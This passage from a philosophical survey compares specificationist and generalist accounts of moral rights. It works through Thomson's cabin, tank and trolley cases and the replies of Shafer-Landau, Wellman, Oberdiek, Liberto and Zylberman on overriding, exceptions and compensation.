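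The argument also relies on the judgment that the rescuers, the manufacturer and the parent owe something. Thomson says at the start of the book that she will treat such judgments as data, and that a reader who thinks them false has as serious an objection as one who finds a mistake in her reasoning. In his 1992 review of the book, Richard Mooney complains that this method amounts to "counting votes" and has little to offer a reader who doubts the premises. His complaint is weaker here than it might be elsewhere, because most specificationists agree that the hiker should pay for the window.

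Another reply is that Thomson is only talking about what other people call prima facie rights. As she reconstructs that idea, X has a prima facie right that Y do something when Y ought to do it, other things being equal, and X would have a full right to it if Y really ought to do it. Thomson thinks that philosophers invented the term only because they assumed that real rights are absolute. She does not mind if readers pencil in "pf" before the word "rights" throughout her book. But she points out that a prima facie theorist would also have to say that Y should seek a release or compensate X for the loss. His prima facie rights would then require the same things of Y as her overridden claims, and the disagreement seems to be mostly about the word.

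In *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number*, Kiesewetter (2023) presents his defence of overridable rights as an inference to the best explanation, and he does not rely on compensation alone. In his example, Alan has promised to help Belma move. He owes this help to Belma in particular, and if he doesn't give it, he has to make up for that. His promise requires him to help unless there is a strong enough reason against it, and it excludes lesser reasons without his having to weigh them. An invitation to a play is one such lesser reason, and it is still excluded if a second, equally good play follows the first. Belma can also release him from the promise. Her neighbour Daria has a moral reason to help too, because she can see that Belma could use a hand, but she has promised nothing and her reason has none of these features. Kiesewetter argues that a reason like Alan's keeps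 its distinctive features even when a weightier reason defeats it, and that the best explanation is that it corresponds to a right.

This makes it harder to explain the debt without a right, because the explanation must also cover why Alan would need Belma's permission to stay away, and why nobody else's would do. A specificationist will probably deny that all the features survive. If Alan has to drive an injured stranger to hospital, the specificationist can say that Alan no longer owes Belma his help that day and needs no permission from her, although he may owe her an explanation and some help on another day.

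## Specificationism: rights that contain their own exceptions

A specificationist who says that Alan no longer owes Belma his help is applying a general view about what rights contain. On this view, phrases such as "the right to life" and "the owner's right to his cabin" are short names for absolute rights that forbid less than the names suggest.

Thomson named the view in her 1976 lecture to argue against it. In her main case, an aggressor attacks in a tank, and his intended victim blows it up to save himself. Most people think the victim may do this. But the aggressor is a human being, and human beings presumably have a right not to be killed. The specificationist holds that they have only some narrower right, which the victim does not breach by blowing up the tank.

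### A moral word or a list of circumstances

Thomson distinguishes two ways of stating the narrower right. *Moral specification* uses a moral word, so that people have only a right not to be killed wrongly or unjustly. *Factual specification* describes the exceptions without moral words. Her first attempt at a factual version is a right not to be killed if you are not trying to kill someone who has every reason to believe that he can save himself only by killing you.

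Thomson had once accepted moral specification herself. *Specifying Constitutional Rights* (Oberdiek 2010) cites her 1971 article on abortion as the most famous statement of specificationism. By 1976 she had given it up, partly because nobody can use a right not to be killed wrongly to explain which killings are wrong.

Factual specification has the opposite problem. It is informative, but the list of exceptions is hard to complete, and Thomson asks, "Where is this to end?" She imagines a second tank driver, a schizophrenic who hallucinates that he is defending his family, and a third, who has arranged for a baby to be strapped to the front of his tank. The victim may presumably fire at them too, so the right needs an exception for people who attack innocently and another for babies who shield attackers. It will need a third for a track workman who is threatening nobody, if a trolley driver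 may turn a runaway trolley towards him to save five others.

The cabin owner's right would need more and more qualifications in much the same way. Suppose it is a right that nobody use the cabin without permission unless they would otherwise die. We would then have to ask whether the exception should also cover a hiker who would lose only her toes, and whether it should still cover one who ignored a storm warning or one who finds the owner already inside with only enough food for one person.

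Thomson also concedes that people have an absolute right not to be killed wrongly, as well as whatever absolute right the factual specifier arrives at, if he ever finishes specifying it. But she holds that people have more than these narrow rights. A specificationist who finds a narrow right that nothing overrides therefore still needs a reason to think that there is no broader right as well.

### Conditions inside a right and conditions on having it

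There are at least three accounts of what happens to an attacker's right to life when someone kills him in self-defence. Gomez (2024) sets out three in *The Defeasibility of Rights*: the attacker forfeited the right, the right contained an exception for his case, or the defender's right overrode it. Forfeiture ends a right, whereas an exception is part of its content. The same distinction applies where nobody has forfeited a right, as in the cabin case. The absence of an emergency can be a condition within the content of the owner's right, or a condition of his having the right at all. Either condition can be factual or moral, which gives four versions of the owner's right.

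| | Exception in the content: the owner has the right even during the blizzard | Condition on existence: the owner has no such right during the blizzard |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A right that the hiker stay out unless she would otherwise die | A right that the hiker stay out, which he has only while she can survive without the cabin |
| Moral | A right that the hiker not enter wrongly | A right that the hiker stay out, which he has only while it would be wrong for her to enter |

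The two moral versions correspond, in that order, to Thomson's Internal-Condition and External-Condition Replies in the case of the promised bananas.

All four versions permit the hiker to enter, but they differ in what they imply about the owner's right over time. Thomson's tank case shows this difference more clearly because the story continues after the attack ends. The tank stalls, and the aggressor gets out, falls, and breaks both ankles. The victim can now escape, so he may no longer kill the aggressor. If the absence of an attack is a condition on having the right not to be killed, the aggressor lost that right when he set off and regained it when the tank stalled. If the exception is part of the right's content, he had the same right throughout, but for a few minutes his circumstances fell under its exception.

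The second description suits anyone who thinks the right not to be killed is a natural right, one that people have simply because they are human. A person cannot lose such a right while remaining human. Shafer-Landau therefore puts the exceptions in the right's content. On his view, a person keeps her full rights until she waives them or forfeits them through wrongdoing.

### Shafer-Landau's argument from duty

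Shafer-Landau's main argument starts from the hiker's permission to enter the cabin. A full right, meaning a real right and not merely a prima facie one, comes with a full duty, and breaching a full duty is always impermissible. Since the hiker may enter, the owner has no full right that she stay out, and any full right he has over the cabin must be narrower. Shafer-Landau adds that we should hesitate to say that a person has a real right not to be killed once we have decided that others may morally kill him.

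The argument is valid, but a generalist who uses "duty" in Hohfeld's sense will not accept that breaching a duty is always impermissible. Shafer-Landau can answer that his scheme is more economical because it goes directly from rights to duties to verdicts, which is a modest advantage. But even if the generalist lets him reserve "duty" for obligations that it is always impermissible to breach, that definition leaves open whether the hiker owes the owner something weaker, which she may permissibly withhold.

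Even if rights are absolute, they are only part of morality. Shafer-Landau allows that needs and special relationships can also create duties, and that a person can be stingy or malicious while acting within his rights. An example might be an owner who was already inside the cabin and charged the hiker a fortune for a biscuit.

Shafer-Landau also argues that specificationism is the only one of the rival views compatible with *moral particularism*, the view that moral life is too varied for general principles. If no feature of a situation has the same moral relevance every time it appears, there can be no general right to property for the storm to override. There could still be rights that belong to a named person at a particular time, in circumstances described in fine detail. Such a right would be too specific to need exceptions, so the argument supports a rather different theory from the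 one he mostly defends. He doesn't say that particularism is true, and most philosophers think it is not.

He objects that nobody has found an acceptable way to balance prima facie rights. A fixed ranking would be too rigid, and choosing whatever does the most good would turn a theory of rights into consequentialism. This seems right, but earlier in the same article he says that working out the content of a specified right is "the very same problem" as balancing prima facie rights. If so, specificationists need a balancing procedure as much as their opponents do, and they need it before they can state any exceptions.

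### Wellman and the order of weighing

Christopher Heath Wellman accepts that the weighing comes first and builds his view on it. In "On Conflicts between Rights" (1995), he describes moral rights as "conclusions established by a balance of the relevant reasons". (Carl Wellman, who published *Real Rights* the same year, is a different philosopher.) The owner's interest in his privacy and furniture counts in favour of a right that the hiker stay out, and her need to stay alive counts against it. Her need is far weightier, so the owner has no such right in the blizzard, though his interests still matter.

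Wellman notes that Feinberg looks at first like a specificationist, since he argues against the prima facie view and distinguishes claims from valid claims. One could say that the owner has a claim to keep the hiker out, meaning that there is something to be said on his side, but that the claim is not valid.

Wellman finds Hohfeld's idea that rights exist within specific relationships the most instructive. The owner's right to his cabin is really many claims, each against a different person. The hiker's need bears only on the owner's claim against her. If a burglar with a warm car waiting came to the door in the same storm, the owner would still have a claim that the burglar stay out. This removes one reason for resisting specificationism, the feeling that it deprives the owner of his property whenever a stranger is in trouble. It does not show that the owner lacks a claim against the hiker,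 and generalists also think every claim is against somebody.

Spafford reads Wellman as holding that the condition bears on whether the owner has a claim, not on what the claim contains. This reading fits the idea that a right is a conclusion drawn from reasons, and that the conclusion changes if the reasons change enough.

Brink would say that Wellman has described only resultant rights, the conclusions of moral argument, and left out the contributory rights that go into it. A case that Brink discusses suggests that ordinary usage doesn't consistently fit either view. In 1964 the Heart of Atlanta Motel, which refused to rent rooms to Black people, challenged the new federal ban on racial discrimination, which the US Supreme Court upheld. Brink describes the ban as a limit on the motel owner's freedom of association, which he counts as a real but defeasible right. Many people would rather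 say that the owner had no right to turn guests away for their race than that he had one and the law justifiably overrode it. Wellman's description seems more natural in the motel case and Brink's in the cabin case, perhaps because the cabin owner's wish to keep strangers out is decent.

### Oberdiek on what property is for

John Oberdiek, an American law professor, defended specificationism in three articles of 2004 and 2008. The main argument of one, "Specifying Rights Out of Necessity", starts from the idea that property rights rest on deeper reasons, plausibly including privacy and the ability to make plans. If those reasons give an owner his right, it should reach only as far as they justify. The right therefore stops in cases of necessity, the lawyers' term for emergencies like the hiker's. Nothing about privacy or planning justifies keeping a freezing woman out of an empty cabin in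 a blizzard, so the owner's right does not extend to excluding her.

A generalist can accept that property rights rest on deeper reasons. The owner's privacy still matters during the storm, and it could still support a right, which the hiker's need overrides. So the argument depends on which reasons determine a right's scope. If only the owner's reasons count, his right may well be general. Oberdiek counts every reason that bears on whether the hiker may enter, including hers. He writes that specificationists identify a right's content "in response to what is justifiable to do under the circumstances". He therefore thinks the seemingly general right not to be killed is really a right not to be killed unjustly, which makes him a moral specificationist.

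It follows that rights are conclusions of moral arguments rather than premises. On this view, a right to free expression is indeterminate until somebody has considered everything relevant to whether a particular person may say a particular thing in a particular setting. Oberdiek still accepts talk of general rights. He regards them as placeholders that sum up some of the considerations that usually matter, and it would be unreasonable to make people argue from first principles every time. Because this shorthand is so useful, people might understandably mistake it for the right itself.

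His 2004 article, "Lost in Moral Space", rejects Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. If a right never conflicts with what is justifiable, every infringement is also a violation, so the distinction is unnecessary. The philosopher Andrew Botterell defended the distinction, focusing mostly on whether it is needed to explain compensation.

Oberdiek's 2010 article, a review of a book by Grégoire Webber, considers whether constitutional rights are specified too. Many constitutions state rights in general terms and then add a clause that limits them. The Canadian Charter, for example, allows "reasonable limits" that the state can justify in a free and democratic society. On the usual approach, a court first asks whether a law touches a right and only then whether the limit is justified. Webber would instead make the limits part of the right. He objects that on the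 usual approach the right covers a great deal but protects nothing, because the outcome depends entirely on whether the limit is justified.

That objection seems overstated, and American law gives some evidence against it. Brink explains that when a law restricts a fundamental right, American courts generally apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. According to a study of federal cases that he cites, 70 per cent of the laws that faced this test failed it, so a right that only covers an activity can still protect it substantially.

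### Fine print

Fully specified rights would take very long to state. Brink says a complete right to free speech would need to mention, among other things, incitement, libel, fighting words, captive audiences, workplace harassment, hate speech, and rules about the time and place of speaking. He adds that a right qualified enough to prevail in one conflict may not prevail in the next, so it isn't fully specified until it prevails in all of them. Few people would understand such rights, and they could hardly be taught to children or appealed to in politics.

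Gomez, who uses default logic to defend generalism, also points out that people accept that birds fly without listing the flightless species first, and don't withdraw the statement when they meet a penguin. Similarly, US constitutional law presumes that political speech is protected, and anyone who wants to restrict it has to show why.

Feinberg objected that no one has fully specified even one right, and that specificationism leaves people ignorant of which rights they have. Shafer-Landau accepts the first point but denies that it counts against specificationism. He argues that a right could exist even if nobody could know its full extent, and that people can know most of what it contains. A cabin owner doesn't need to know about every possible emergency to know that teenagers may not hold a party in his living room.

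Oberdiek thinks that moral rights depend on the moral and empirical facts, and that controversy or uncertainty about those facts is usually beside the point. Constitutional rights differ, because a constitution is legitimate only if it takes account of what the people it governs believe. He considers this a real reason to keep constitutional rights general, but ultimately rejects it. He says that people who agree on "free expression" in the abstract often disagree once a hard case arises, and that Americans have never agreed about abortion even in the abstract.

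These replies show that a right may exist even if nobody can state it in full. They do less to show that such a right could do what people want from rights, such as letting a person know in advance what she can demand. Specificationists have to rely mostly on the placeholders for that.

### The woman on the side track

The trolley case is harder for specificationism than the cabin case because a life is at stake. In Shafer-Landau's version, a train whose brakes have failed is heading for five innocent people. The conductor can do nothing except turn it onto a side track, where one innocent woman is trapped. If he may do so, a specificationist must say that she has no right that he not kill her in this way. But she has done nothing wrong and consented to nothing. It seems incredible that she could lose her right to life because five strangers are on another track.

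Thomson found it quite implausible that the person on the side track "has ceased to have a right to not be killed". This is a serious objection to views on which the circumstances determine whether a right exists. Shafer-Landau replies that she loses nothing, because she still has the right she always had, and it never protected her against being killed in these circumstances.

Shafer-Landau then considers a version of the objection that appeals to equality. All six people have the same morally relevant natural features, so they have the same right to life and therefore the same protection against being killed. It seems to follow that the conductor may not kill any of them, but at least one must die. Shafer-Landau notes that a specificationist could accept this reasoning and conclude that the conductor faces a genuine dilemma, with no permissible option. He prefers to deny the last step,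 because people can hold the same right, with the same exceptions, without being in the circumstances that an exception describes.

He gives the example of two people who each have a right not to be killed unless they credibly threaten to kill someone immediately. If one of them aims a loaded pistol at someone, other people may kill him but not his companion, although the two have identical rights. In the trolley case, whose circumstances fit the exception is a matter of luck. Shafer-Landau declines to say what the exception is, but suppose it covers anyone whom a driver can't avoid killing when he steers a runaway train away from a larger group. All six people hold a right with this exception. If the woman had swapped places with one of the five that morning, the conductor could permissibly kill him instead.

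Shafer-Landau's account also works if the conductor must not turn the train. In that case, the right that all six people hold forbids him to turn it, perhaps because that would be intentional killing, but permits him to let it run on. The five, rather than the woman, then have the bad luck.

The reply is consistent, but it has several drawbacks. Shafer-Landau admits one of them, that people turn out to be mistaken more often about who has which rights. On his view, nobody has ever had an unqualified right to life, though it is natural to think that the woman has one.

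The pistol example also makes the reply look better than it is. It seems fair that the gunman is no longer safe largely because he chose to take aim, but the woman made no choice at all. Shafer-Landau accepts this and correctly concludes that what people deserve does not settle everything that others may do to them, though this conclusion offers her little consolation.

The equality he preserves is also rather thin. Every commoner could hold, on identical terms, a right not to be killed except when a duke finds their death convenient. Luck would then determine whose death a duke found convenient. Having the same right as everyone else is worth little unless its exceptions are fair, and something other than the idea of specification has to make them fair.

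This gives generalists less of an advantage than it may seem to. On their view, too, the woman may be killed because of where five other people are standing, so luck matters just as much to whether she survives. But they can say the conductor acts against a right of hers, whereas for Shafer-Landau he does nothing that she had a claim against, which is hard to accept about somebody's death. Generalists who follow Thomson can't support their description by pointing to a debt, because she doesn't think the trolley driver owes the dead person's heirs any compensation. They have to rely on the conviction that an innocent person still has her right to life when she needs it.

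### What the theory leaves open

The duke's exception is silly, but specificationism does not rule it out. Shafer-Landau calls the theory normatively neutral. It describes the structure of rights and explains what happens when they seem to conflict, but it does not by itself imply how many exceptions a right has, how general they are, or what they are. Answering those questions requires a moral theory of killing or of property. Two specificationists can therefore disagree about whether the conductor may turn the train, and either of them can agree with a generalist.

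Shafer-Landau concludes that nobody can choose among the theories by asking which produces the most attractive set of rights. If everyone agrees that the hiker may enter the cabin, each theory can describe her permission in its own terms. He still thinks the choice matters and that there are other grounds for it, such as how well each theory explains why acts are right or wrong. Some later specificationists give up part of this neutrality by allowing only other people's rights to limit a right.

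He extends the neutrality to compensation. A specificationist could hold that people owe compensation if and only if they have violated a right, in which case the hiker owes the owner nothing. Or she could hold a much more complicated view on which the hiker owes him the full price of his furniture. Shafer-Landau himself thinks the hiker very likely does owe something. In his 2008 article on necessity, Oberdiek argues that because of the gap in the owner's property right, that right grounds no duty to compensate him, though this doesn't rule out a duty with some other basis. So a specificationist can agree with nearly everyone that the hiker should pay for the window, but her theory of rights gives her no particular reason to think so.

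## Whether specified rights can explain why an act is wrong

A specificationist can't tell from the owner's right alone whether the hiker should pay for the window, and she may not be able to tell whether the hiker is allowed to break it at all. People often cite rights to explain why an act is wrong, saying, for example, that you may not burn that chair, because it is someone else's. In her 1976 lecture, Thomson doubted that a right could explain why an act is wrong once a philosopher had added an exception to it for every permissible case.

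Thomson objects that moral specification is circular. If someone asks why the victim may blow up the tank, the moral specifier answers that the aggressor has only a right not to be killed wrongly, and that the victim would not be killing him wrongly. Thomson can put up with some circles, but she thinks "this circle is too small" because the answer only restates that the victim may kill the aggressor, which is what it was supposed to explain.

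Factual specification contains no moral words, but she thinks that a similar circle turns up there too. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The specified right not to be killed has an exception for every kind of case in which killing is permissible.
2. The only way to find out what those exceptions are is to find out when killing is permissible.
3. Someone who had to know that a killing was permissible in order to state the right cannot then use the right to explain why it is permissible.
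4. So the specified right cannot explain which killings are permissible and which are wrong.

Step 3 is doubtful as it stands. A doctor may be able to identify a patient's virus only from the rash, and the virus still explains the rash. But the virus is there whether or not anybody has looked, so a specificationist who wants to use the same defence needs something other than the verdicts to settle which exceptions a right has. Wellman and Oberdiek can't easily provide this. They regard a right as a conclusion from all the reasons that bear on an act, so on their view those reasons explain the verdict, rather than the right.

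### Rights that nobody knows

Thomson also wondered whether anybody knows what the fully specified right to life is. Feinberg developed this worry a year later. He thought that a full statement of the right would fill a book, and that its author would have to take sides on abortion and capital punishment. People who now agree that there is a right to life would split into "a hundred quarreling sects". He allowed that some specified rights are beyond dispute, such as a right not to be shot in the back of the head by someone who wants your money for luxuries. Beyond such examples, he thought, specificationists can call rights absolute only if they admit that they don't know, and can't agree, which rights these are.

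This is a little unfair, because two generalists who accept the same right to life can also disagree about whether the state may execute a murderer. Feinberg thought that killing in self-defence does not infringe the aggressor's right to life, and that explaining why might require either the prima facie view or full specification. So the limits of his right to life may be just as hard to state. But he is correct that generalists can say something short that nearly everyone accepts, and mean it literally.

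Shafer-Landau answered that people can know most of a right without knowing all of it. This helps more with permissions than with prohibitions. To show that the hiker may enter the cabin, a specificationist needs to know of only one exception that covers the hiker. To show that someone else may not enter, the specificationist needs to know that no exception covers that person, including exceptions nobody has thought of yet. People are often quite sure that none does, as when teenagers want to hold a party in the cabin. But they are sure because they can see that nothing justifies the party, which is the kind of knowledge the right was supposed to provide.

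### A short list of exceptions

Shafer-Landau thinks Thomson has the wrong sort of list in mind. She seems to picture an endless series of individual verdicts, with names and unique circumstances, but a specificationist could hold that the exceptions are few and that each describes a kind of situation that can recur. The right could then serve as a premise. Suppose nobody may use another person's cabin without permission unless he would otherwise die. A particular teenager would not otherwise die, so he may not use the cabin without permission. For Shafer-Landau, this is the standard way a moral principle explains a verdict: together with the facts, it entails the verdict.

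If the list is short, this is a good answer to Thomson. A person could work out the principle from a few clear cases and then apply it to cases she had never considered, much as scientists apply a law to events they did not use to establish it. But specificationism leaves open how many exceptions there are, and Thomson's three tanks and trolley cases suggest there are a lot. Shafer-Landau admits that if particularism is true and no general list is possible, rights can explain verdicts only in quite a weak sense.

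Even a short list of exceptions might be incomplete. When someone thinks of a new case in which the right seems to forbid an act that morality requires, the specificationist adds another exception. To critics, this looks like patching the theory after the fact. Shafer-Landau replies that moral philosophers of every kind revise their principles when they meet a hard case, and also revise their judgments about cases when a principle has enough support, a method usually called reflective equilibrium. This reply succeeds only if specificationists sometimes revise their judgments as well as their principles. A specificationist who adds an exception whenever a case seems to call for one, and never changes her mind about the case, is not using her principle to explain anything.

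### Whether general rights explain more

A better reply is that generalists have the same difficulty. Shafer-Landau points out that, to find out when a right is overridden, they weigh the same considerations that a specificationist weighs when she writes an exception. If this weighing prevents specified rights from explaining why an act is wrong, it should prevent general rights from doing so too.

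Thomson had already noticed the problem. In the same lecture she asks what it means to say that the aggressor's right is overridden. If it means only that the victim may infringe the right, the generalist's explanation is circular too. If it means that the victim has a more stringent right, the generalist has to say which right that is and what makes it more stringent. It can't be a right to preserve one's life, because a starving person may not kill and eat someone to survive. Nor can it be a right to preserve one's life against attack, because a person at gunpoint may not shove a bystander into the line of fire. A right to kill anyone who gives the victim every reason to expect that he will be killed otherwise produces the correct verdict, but only because it was tailored to do so. She thinks that anyone who invents a similar right for trolley drivers is avoiding the philosophical work.

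An unqualified right to life also can't by itself explain why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy person to save five patients, though many people would say it does. The workman on the side track has the same right, and Thomson thinks that the driver may kill him to save five. She ends the lecture by allowing that saying someone has a right may only be a way of talking about what is permissible that groups similar cases together.

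On Thomson's later account, the stringency of a claim depends on how bad its infringement would be for the holder. If so, a generalist can estimate a claim's stringency before knowing whether anyone may infringe it. This gives generalists only a small advantage, because specificationists could use the same measure to decide where the exceptions lie. The account also doesn't settle how much good on the other side is enough to justify infringing a claim. Thomson (1990) admits that anyone who denies that claims entail "oughts" still has the hard task of explaining how the two are connected.

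Shafer-Landau goes further and argues that general rights fail Thomson's own test. A specified right and a full description of the blizzard together entail a verdict on whether the hiker may enter, but the owner's general right and the same description do not, because something might override that right. This is true, but a consideration can help to explain a verdict without entailing it. The owner's general right helps to explain why the hiker needs a reason as serious as survival, and why wanting a pleasant place to eat lunch would not be enough.

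An overridden consideration can change the outcome later. In another version of Kiesewetter's example, an old friend of Alan's is in town for just one day. Suppose that seeing him outweighs Alan's promise to help Belma move. Alan then learns that an equally important friend will be helping with the move. He should now help Belma, because the promise and the second friendship together outweigh the first friendship. That would make no sense if the promise had stopped counting. A specificationist can agree that the promise still counted as a reason but deny that Belma still had a right.

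Specificationists and generalists also disagree about whether rights can guide action. Specificationists object that a right doesn't tell people what to do if something else might override it, while generalists object that people can't follow a right when they don't know its exceptions. Danny Frederick (2014) thinks both objections are mistaken, although he is a generalist and argues for that view from moral remainders. He seems to be right about guidance. Drivers stop at red lights without knowing every exemption for ambulances and police escorts, and they would stop just as reliably if they thought of the exemptions as cases in which something more important overrides the rule. But a rule can guide people without explaining why an act is wrong, so Frederick's view, even if correct, doesn't answer Thomson's objection.

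### What is left for the right to do

In "Two Men and a Plank" (2001), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein makes a related objection that doesn't depend on how anyone discovers the exceptions. Her title refers to an ancient puzzle about two shipwrecked men and a plank that will keep only one afloat. To avoid a conflict of rights, a specificationist has to compare the men's claims and award the right to whoever has the stronger one. Finkelstein argues that there is then "no longer any need for the assignment of rights", because the comparison has already determined who may keep the plank. Even a short, general list of exceptions wouldn't help, since comparing claims would also have determined what was on the list.

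Wellman more or less concedes this, granting that citing a specified right is not explanatory in the robust sense that Thomson wants, since the right "merely marks, rather than explains, the relevant moral reasons". Similarly, people can infer from a jury's verdict that the evidence was strong enough, but the verdict is not further evidence. Such a marker is useful to someone who trusts the weighing and doesn't want to repeat it, but not to someone who doubts that the owner is entitled to keep her out. As Brink explains, citing the verdict in that case would only restate the conclusion in dispute. Brink compares the view that only verdicts are rights with John Chipman Gray's theory of law, on which statutes are merely sources of law and the law is whatever the courts finally decide.

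A specificationist might say that a right adds to the verdict because it determines whom the hiker would wrong by entering and who could give her permission. But Finkelstein's underlying claims presumably do this already, since each man's claim to the plank is his own. Kiesewetter argues that an absolutist who accepts such weighable claims and reserves the word "right" for the ones that prevail differs from a generalist only in terminology. Wellman could avoid this conclusion by calling the inputs reasons or interests instead of claims, but he would then have to explain how reasons that are not owed to anyone can give a particular person a right.

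Phillip Montague, who favours the prima facie view, had objected in 1988 that specificationism makes the hiker's act look morally insignificant, because if she acted against no right, it is hard to see why what she did to the owner mattered. Shafer-Landau answered that the considerations on the owner's side remain even when they do not amount to a right, and that they play the same role as Montague's overridden prima facie rights. This answers Montague fairly, but it strengthens Finkelstein's case, because the considerations again provide the explanation.

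In 2015 Montague returned to the subject and argued that specified principles are useless in practice as premises for working out what rights a particular person has, and that specificationism is self-defeating in theory. He thinks that an exception is justified only if it has a basis in ethical theory. So, he says, a person who wonders whether she may kill a culpable attacker would need a principle that also helps to settle whether the state may execute murderers. Many people are confident about self-defence but unsure about execution, so they are probably not reasoning from such a principle.

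A specificationist can reply that one exception is enough to show that the defender may act, whatever the other exceptions are. She will find it harder to show that a killing is wrong. And if an ethical theory has to supply the exceptions, it is not obvious why anyone should appeal to the specified right when the theory could directly determine whether the act is wrong.

### Liberto's Restricted Account

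The views Montague criticized included a compromise between specificationism and generalism that Liberto (2014), in *The Moral Specification of Rights*, calls the Restricted Account. On Liberto's account, a right contains an exception if and only if the exception has the same justification that rights have within the broader ethical theory. Acting on any other justified exception permissibly infringes the right.

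Under this rule, the exceptions come from something other than the verdicts, as Thomson's objection seemed to require. Someone who knows why people have property rights can work out some of the exceptions to those rights without first deciding what everybody may do, and can then argue from the right to a verdict. But she has to accept that the right will not always yield a verdict, because something outside it may override it. Robert Mullins has observed that this puts the account closer to generalism.

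How the rule applies to the cabin depends on what justifies property rights. Suppose people have these rights because they are all better off when they respect one another's possessions. They are also all better off if hikers need not freeze outside empty cabins, so the exception has the same justification as the right. It therefore belongs inside the right, and the hiker infringes nothing. John Locke's theory of property would probably give the same result, since he held that God gave the earth to people for their preservation and that someone in extreme want has a title to another person's surplus.

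Suppose, as Oberdiek does, that property rights rest on privacy and the ability to make plans. The hiker's exception rests on her need to stay alive, which has nothing to do with the owner's privacy or plans. The exception is therefore not part of the owner's right, and the hiker permissibly infringes that right. Oberdiek reached the opposite conclusion from the same starting point because he asked whether privacy and planning justify keeping the hiker out, whereas under Liberto's rule we ask whether they justify letting her in.

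The explanation of the hiker's debt varies in the same way. If the exception lies outside the right, her infringement can explain why she must pay, as it does for Thomson. If the exception is part of the right, something else must explain the debt. This is slightly awkward, because whether the owner can cite an infringed right when he asks for payment then depends on the ultimate justification of property, about which he and the hiker may have no opinion.

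The rule also requires a way to tell when two justifications are the same. Utilitarians trace every right and exception to welfare, so for them the Restricted Account seems to be no different from ordinary specificationism. A pluralist like Ross, who recognises several independent moral considerations, would build far fewer exceptions into rights. Even on Oberdiek's view of property, one could say that the right and the hiker's exception both exist to let people lead their own lives, which would make the exception part of the right again.

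### Zylberman's Holistic Specification

Ariel Zylberman (2022) thinks both sides have relied too much on balancing. Prima facie theorists balance considerations to decide which rights prevail, while Wellman, Shafer-Landau and Oberdiek balance them to decide what rights contain. Zylberman's alternative, Holistic Specification, keeps rights absolute but rules out balancing them against other values. On this view, only other moral rights can limit what a right contains, and within those limits the matching duty binds people however much good they could do by breaching it.

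Zylberman finds a similar idea in Jeremy Waldron's discussion of Nazi speech. Waldron argued that people who ban Nazi speeches need not believe that the ban will protect more rights overall. They can object that the speeches are "incompatible with the very idea of the right they are asserting". The limit on free speech then comes from what a right to speak could be if everyone has it, without any need to compare a speech's harm with its benefits.

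If this works, it answers Thomson and Finkelstein better than Shafer-Landau's replies do. Someone who cites the owner's right is then ruling out whole classes of argument rather than reporting the result of weighing everything. For example, she rules out the argument that the neighbours would enjoy the cabin more than its owner does.

The cabin case depends on whether the hiker has a right against the owner. Her interest in survival, however strong, cannot limit his right. Feinberg takes the right to life to include a claim that others not let a person die when they could save her without danger to themselves. If the hiker has that claim, the owner has a duty to let her shelter in the cabin, so his property right cannot include a right to keep her out. On Zylberman's model, a libertarian who denies that anyone has a right to be rescued would have to conclude that the hiker violates the owner's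 right.

It is less clear why the property right should be the one to give way. One could just as well narrow the hiker's right to rescue so that it doesn't extend to other people's property. Zylberman can't reply that her life matters more than the owner's furniture, because that would be balancing. Perhaps he could say that people with equal rights cannot reasonably require one person to die to preserve another's furniture. But it is hard to see why that requirement is unreasonable without comparing the importance of a life with that of furniture.

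The model also seems too strict when nobody's rights are at stake on the other side. Suppose a lost dog will freeze outside the cabin, and suppose dogs have no moral rights. On this model, a passer-by who breaks the window to put the dog inside would violate the owner's right, although many people would think the dog's suffering was reason enough to break it. Neither Thomson nor Wellman has to accept this result. Large numbers raise a similar problem. Zylberman suspects that his view would forbid torturing one person even to save indefinitely many others, and he leaves open what it implies about turning a trolley towards one person to save five.

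Zylberman says that his model makes remedial duties, such as the duty to compensate, less mysterious. The cabin case suggests one way it might. If only rights can limit the owner's right, the hiker's right to rescue should limit it no further than her rescue requires. She needs to get inside and keep warm, but she doesn't need the owner to bear the cost. He therefore keeps whatever part of his right is compatible with her survival, including a right that she not use his cabin and burn his furniture without paying for them. She breaches no right by breaking the window, but she would violate this one if she could pay and refused. This right has a compensation clause, a condition that allows others to use the property only if they pay. If property rights contain such clauses, the hiker can owe the owner money without having infringed his right.

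## Whether owing compensation shows that a right was infringed

If the hiker can owe money under a compensation clause, her debt does not prove that she infringed anything. Generalists have often argued as though it did. Shafer-Landau finds an argument of this kind against specificationism in both Feinberg and Thomson:

1. The hiker owes the owner compensation.
2. A person owes compensation only if she has infringed a right.
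3. So the hiker infringed one of the owner's rights.

Since the hiker acted permissibly, (3) would mean that people can permissibly infringe rights, which specificationists deny. The argument is valid. Its second premise, which Shafer-Landau calls the infringement thesis, makes infringement a necessary condition of owing compensation.

Philosophers often confuse the claim that owing compensation shows a right was infringed with what Spafford calls the compensation thesis. This thesis holds that anyone who imposes a cost on someone by infringing their right thereby owes them at least partial compensation, so a costly infringement is sufficient for a debt. He adds that only the infringer has this duty.

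Neither thesis entails the other. Every raffle winner had a ticket, but most people with tickets win nothing, so we can infer a ticket from a win but not a win from a ticket. The argument against specificationism likewise needs to infer an infringement from a debt of compensation. Spafford himself seems to confuse the two theses when he writes that generalists who treat the hiker's debt as evidence of an infringed claim "presuppose the compensation thesis". They need the infringement thesis to deduce the infringement from the debt.

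The compensation thesis still matters to them if, like Thomson, they are making an inference to the best explanation. The debt is good evidence of an infringement if we would expect a debt had the hiker infringed a right, and no debt otherwise. The compensation thesis supports the first expectation, and the infringement thesis supports the second.

### The petrol station

Shafer-Landau's counterexample to the infringement thesis is a driver who fills her tank at a petrol station. She must pay the owner, but she has infringed none of his rights.

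The obvious reply is that a price is not compensation. Compensation makes up for a loss, whereas the driver bought petrol that the station owner had offered for sale. The station owner can also set any price he likes, and a driver who finds it too high can go elsewhere. The hiker owes the cabin owner roughly what it costs to mend the window and replace the food and furniture, not $30,000 for three nights, even if he would never have let the cabin for less than $10,000 a night.

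This reply seems right, but it only deals with sales. An insurer who pays for the cabin window compensates the owner for a real loss without having infringed any right. So generalists have to restrict the infringement thesis to debts that nobody took on by agreement. This weakens their position only a little, because the hiker never agreed to pay for anything.

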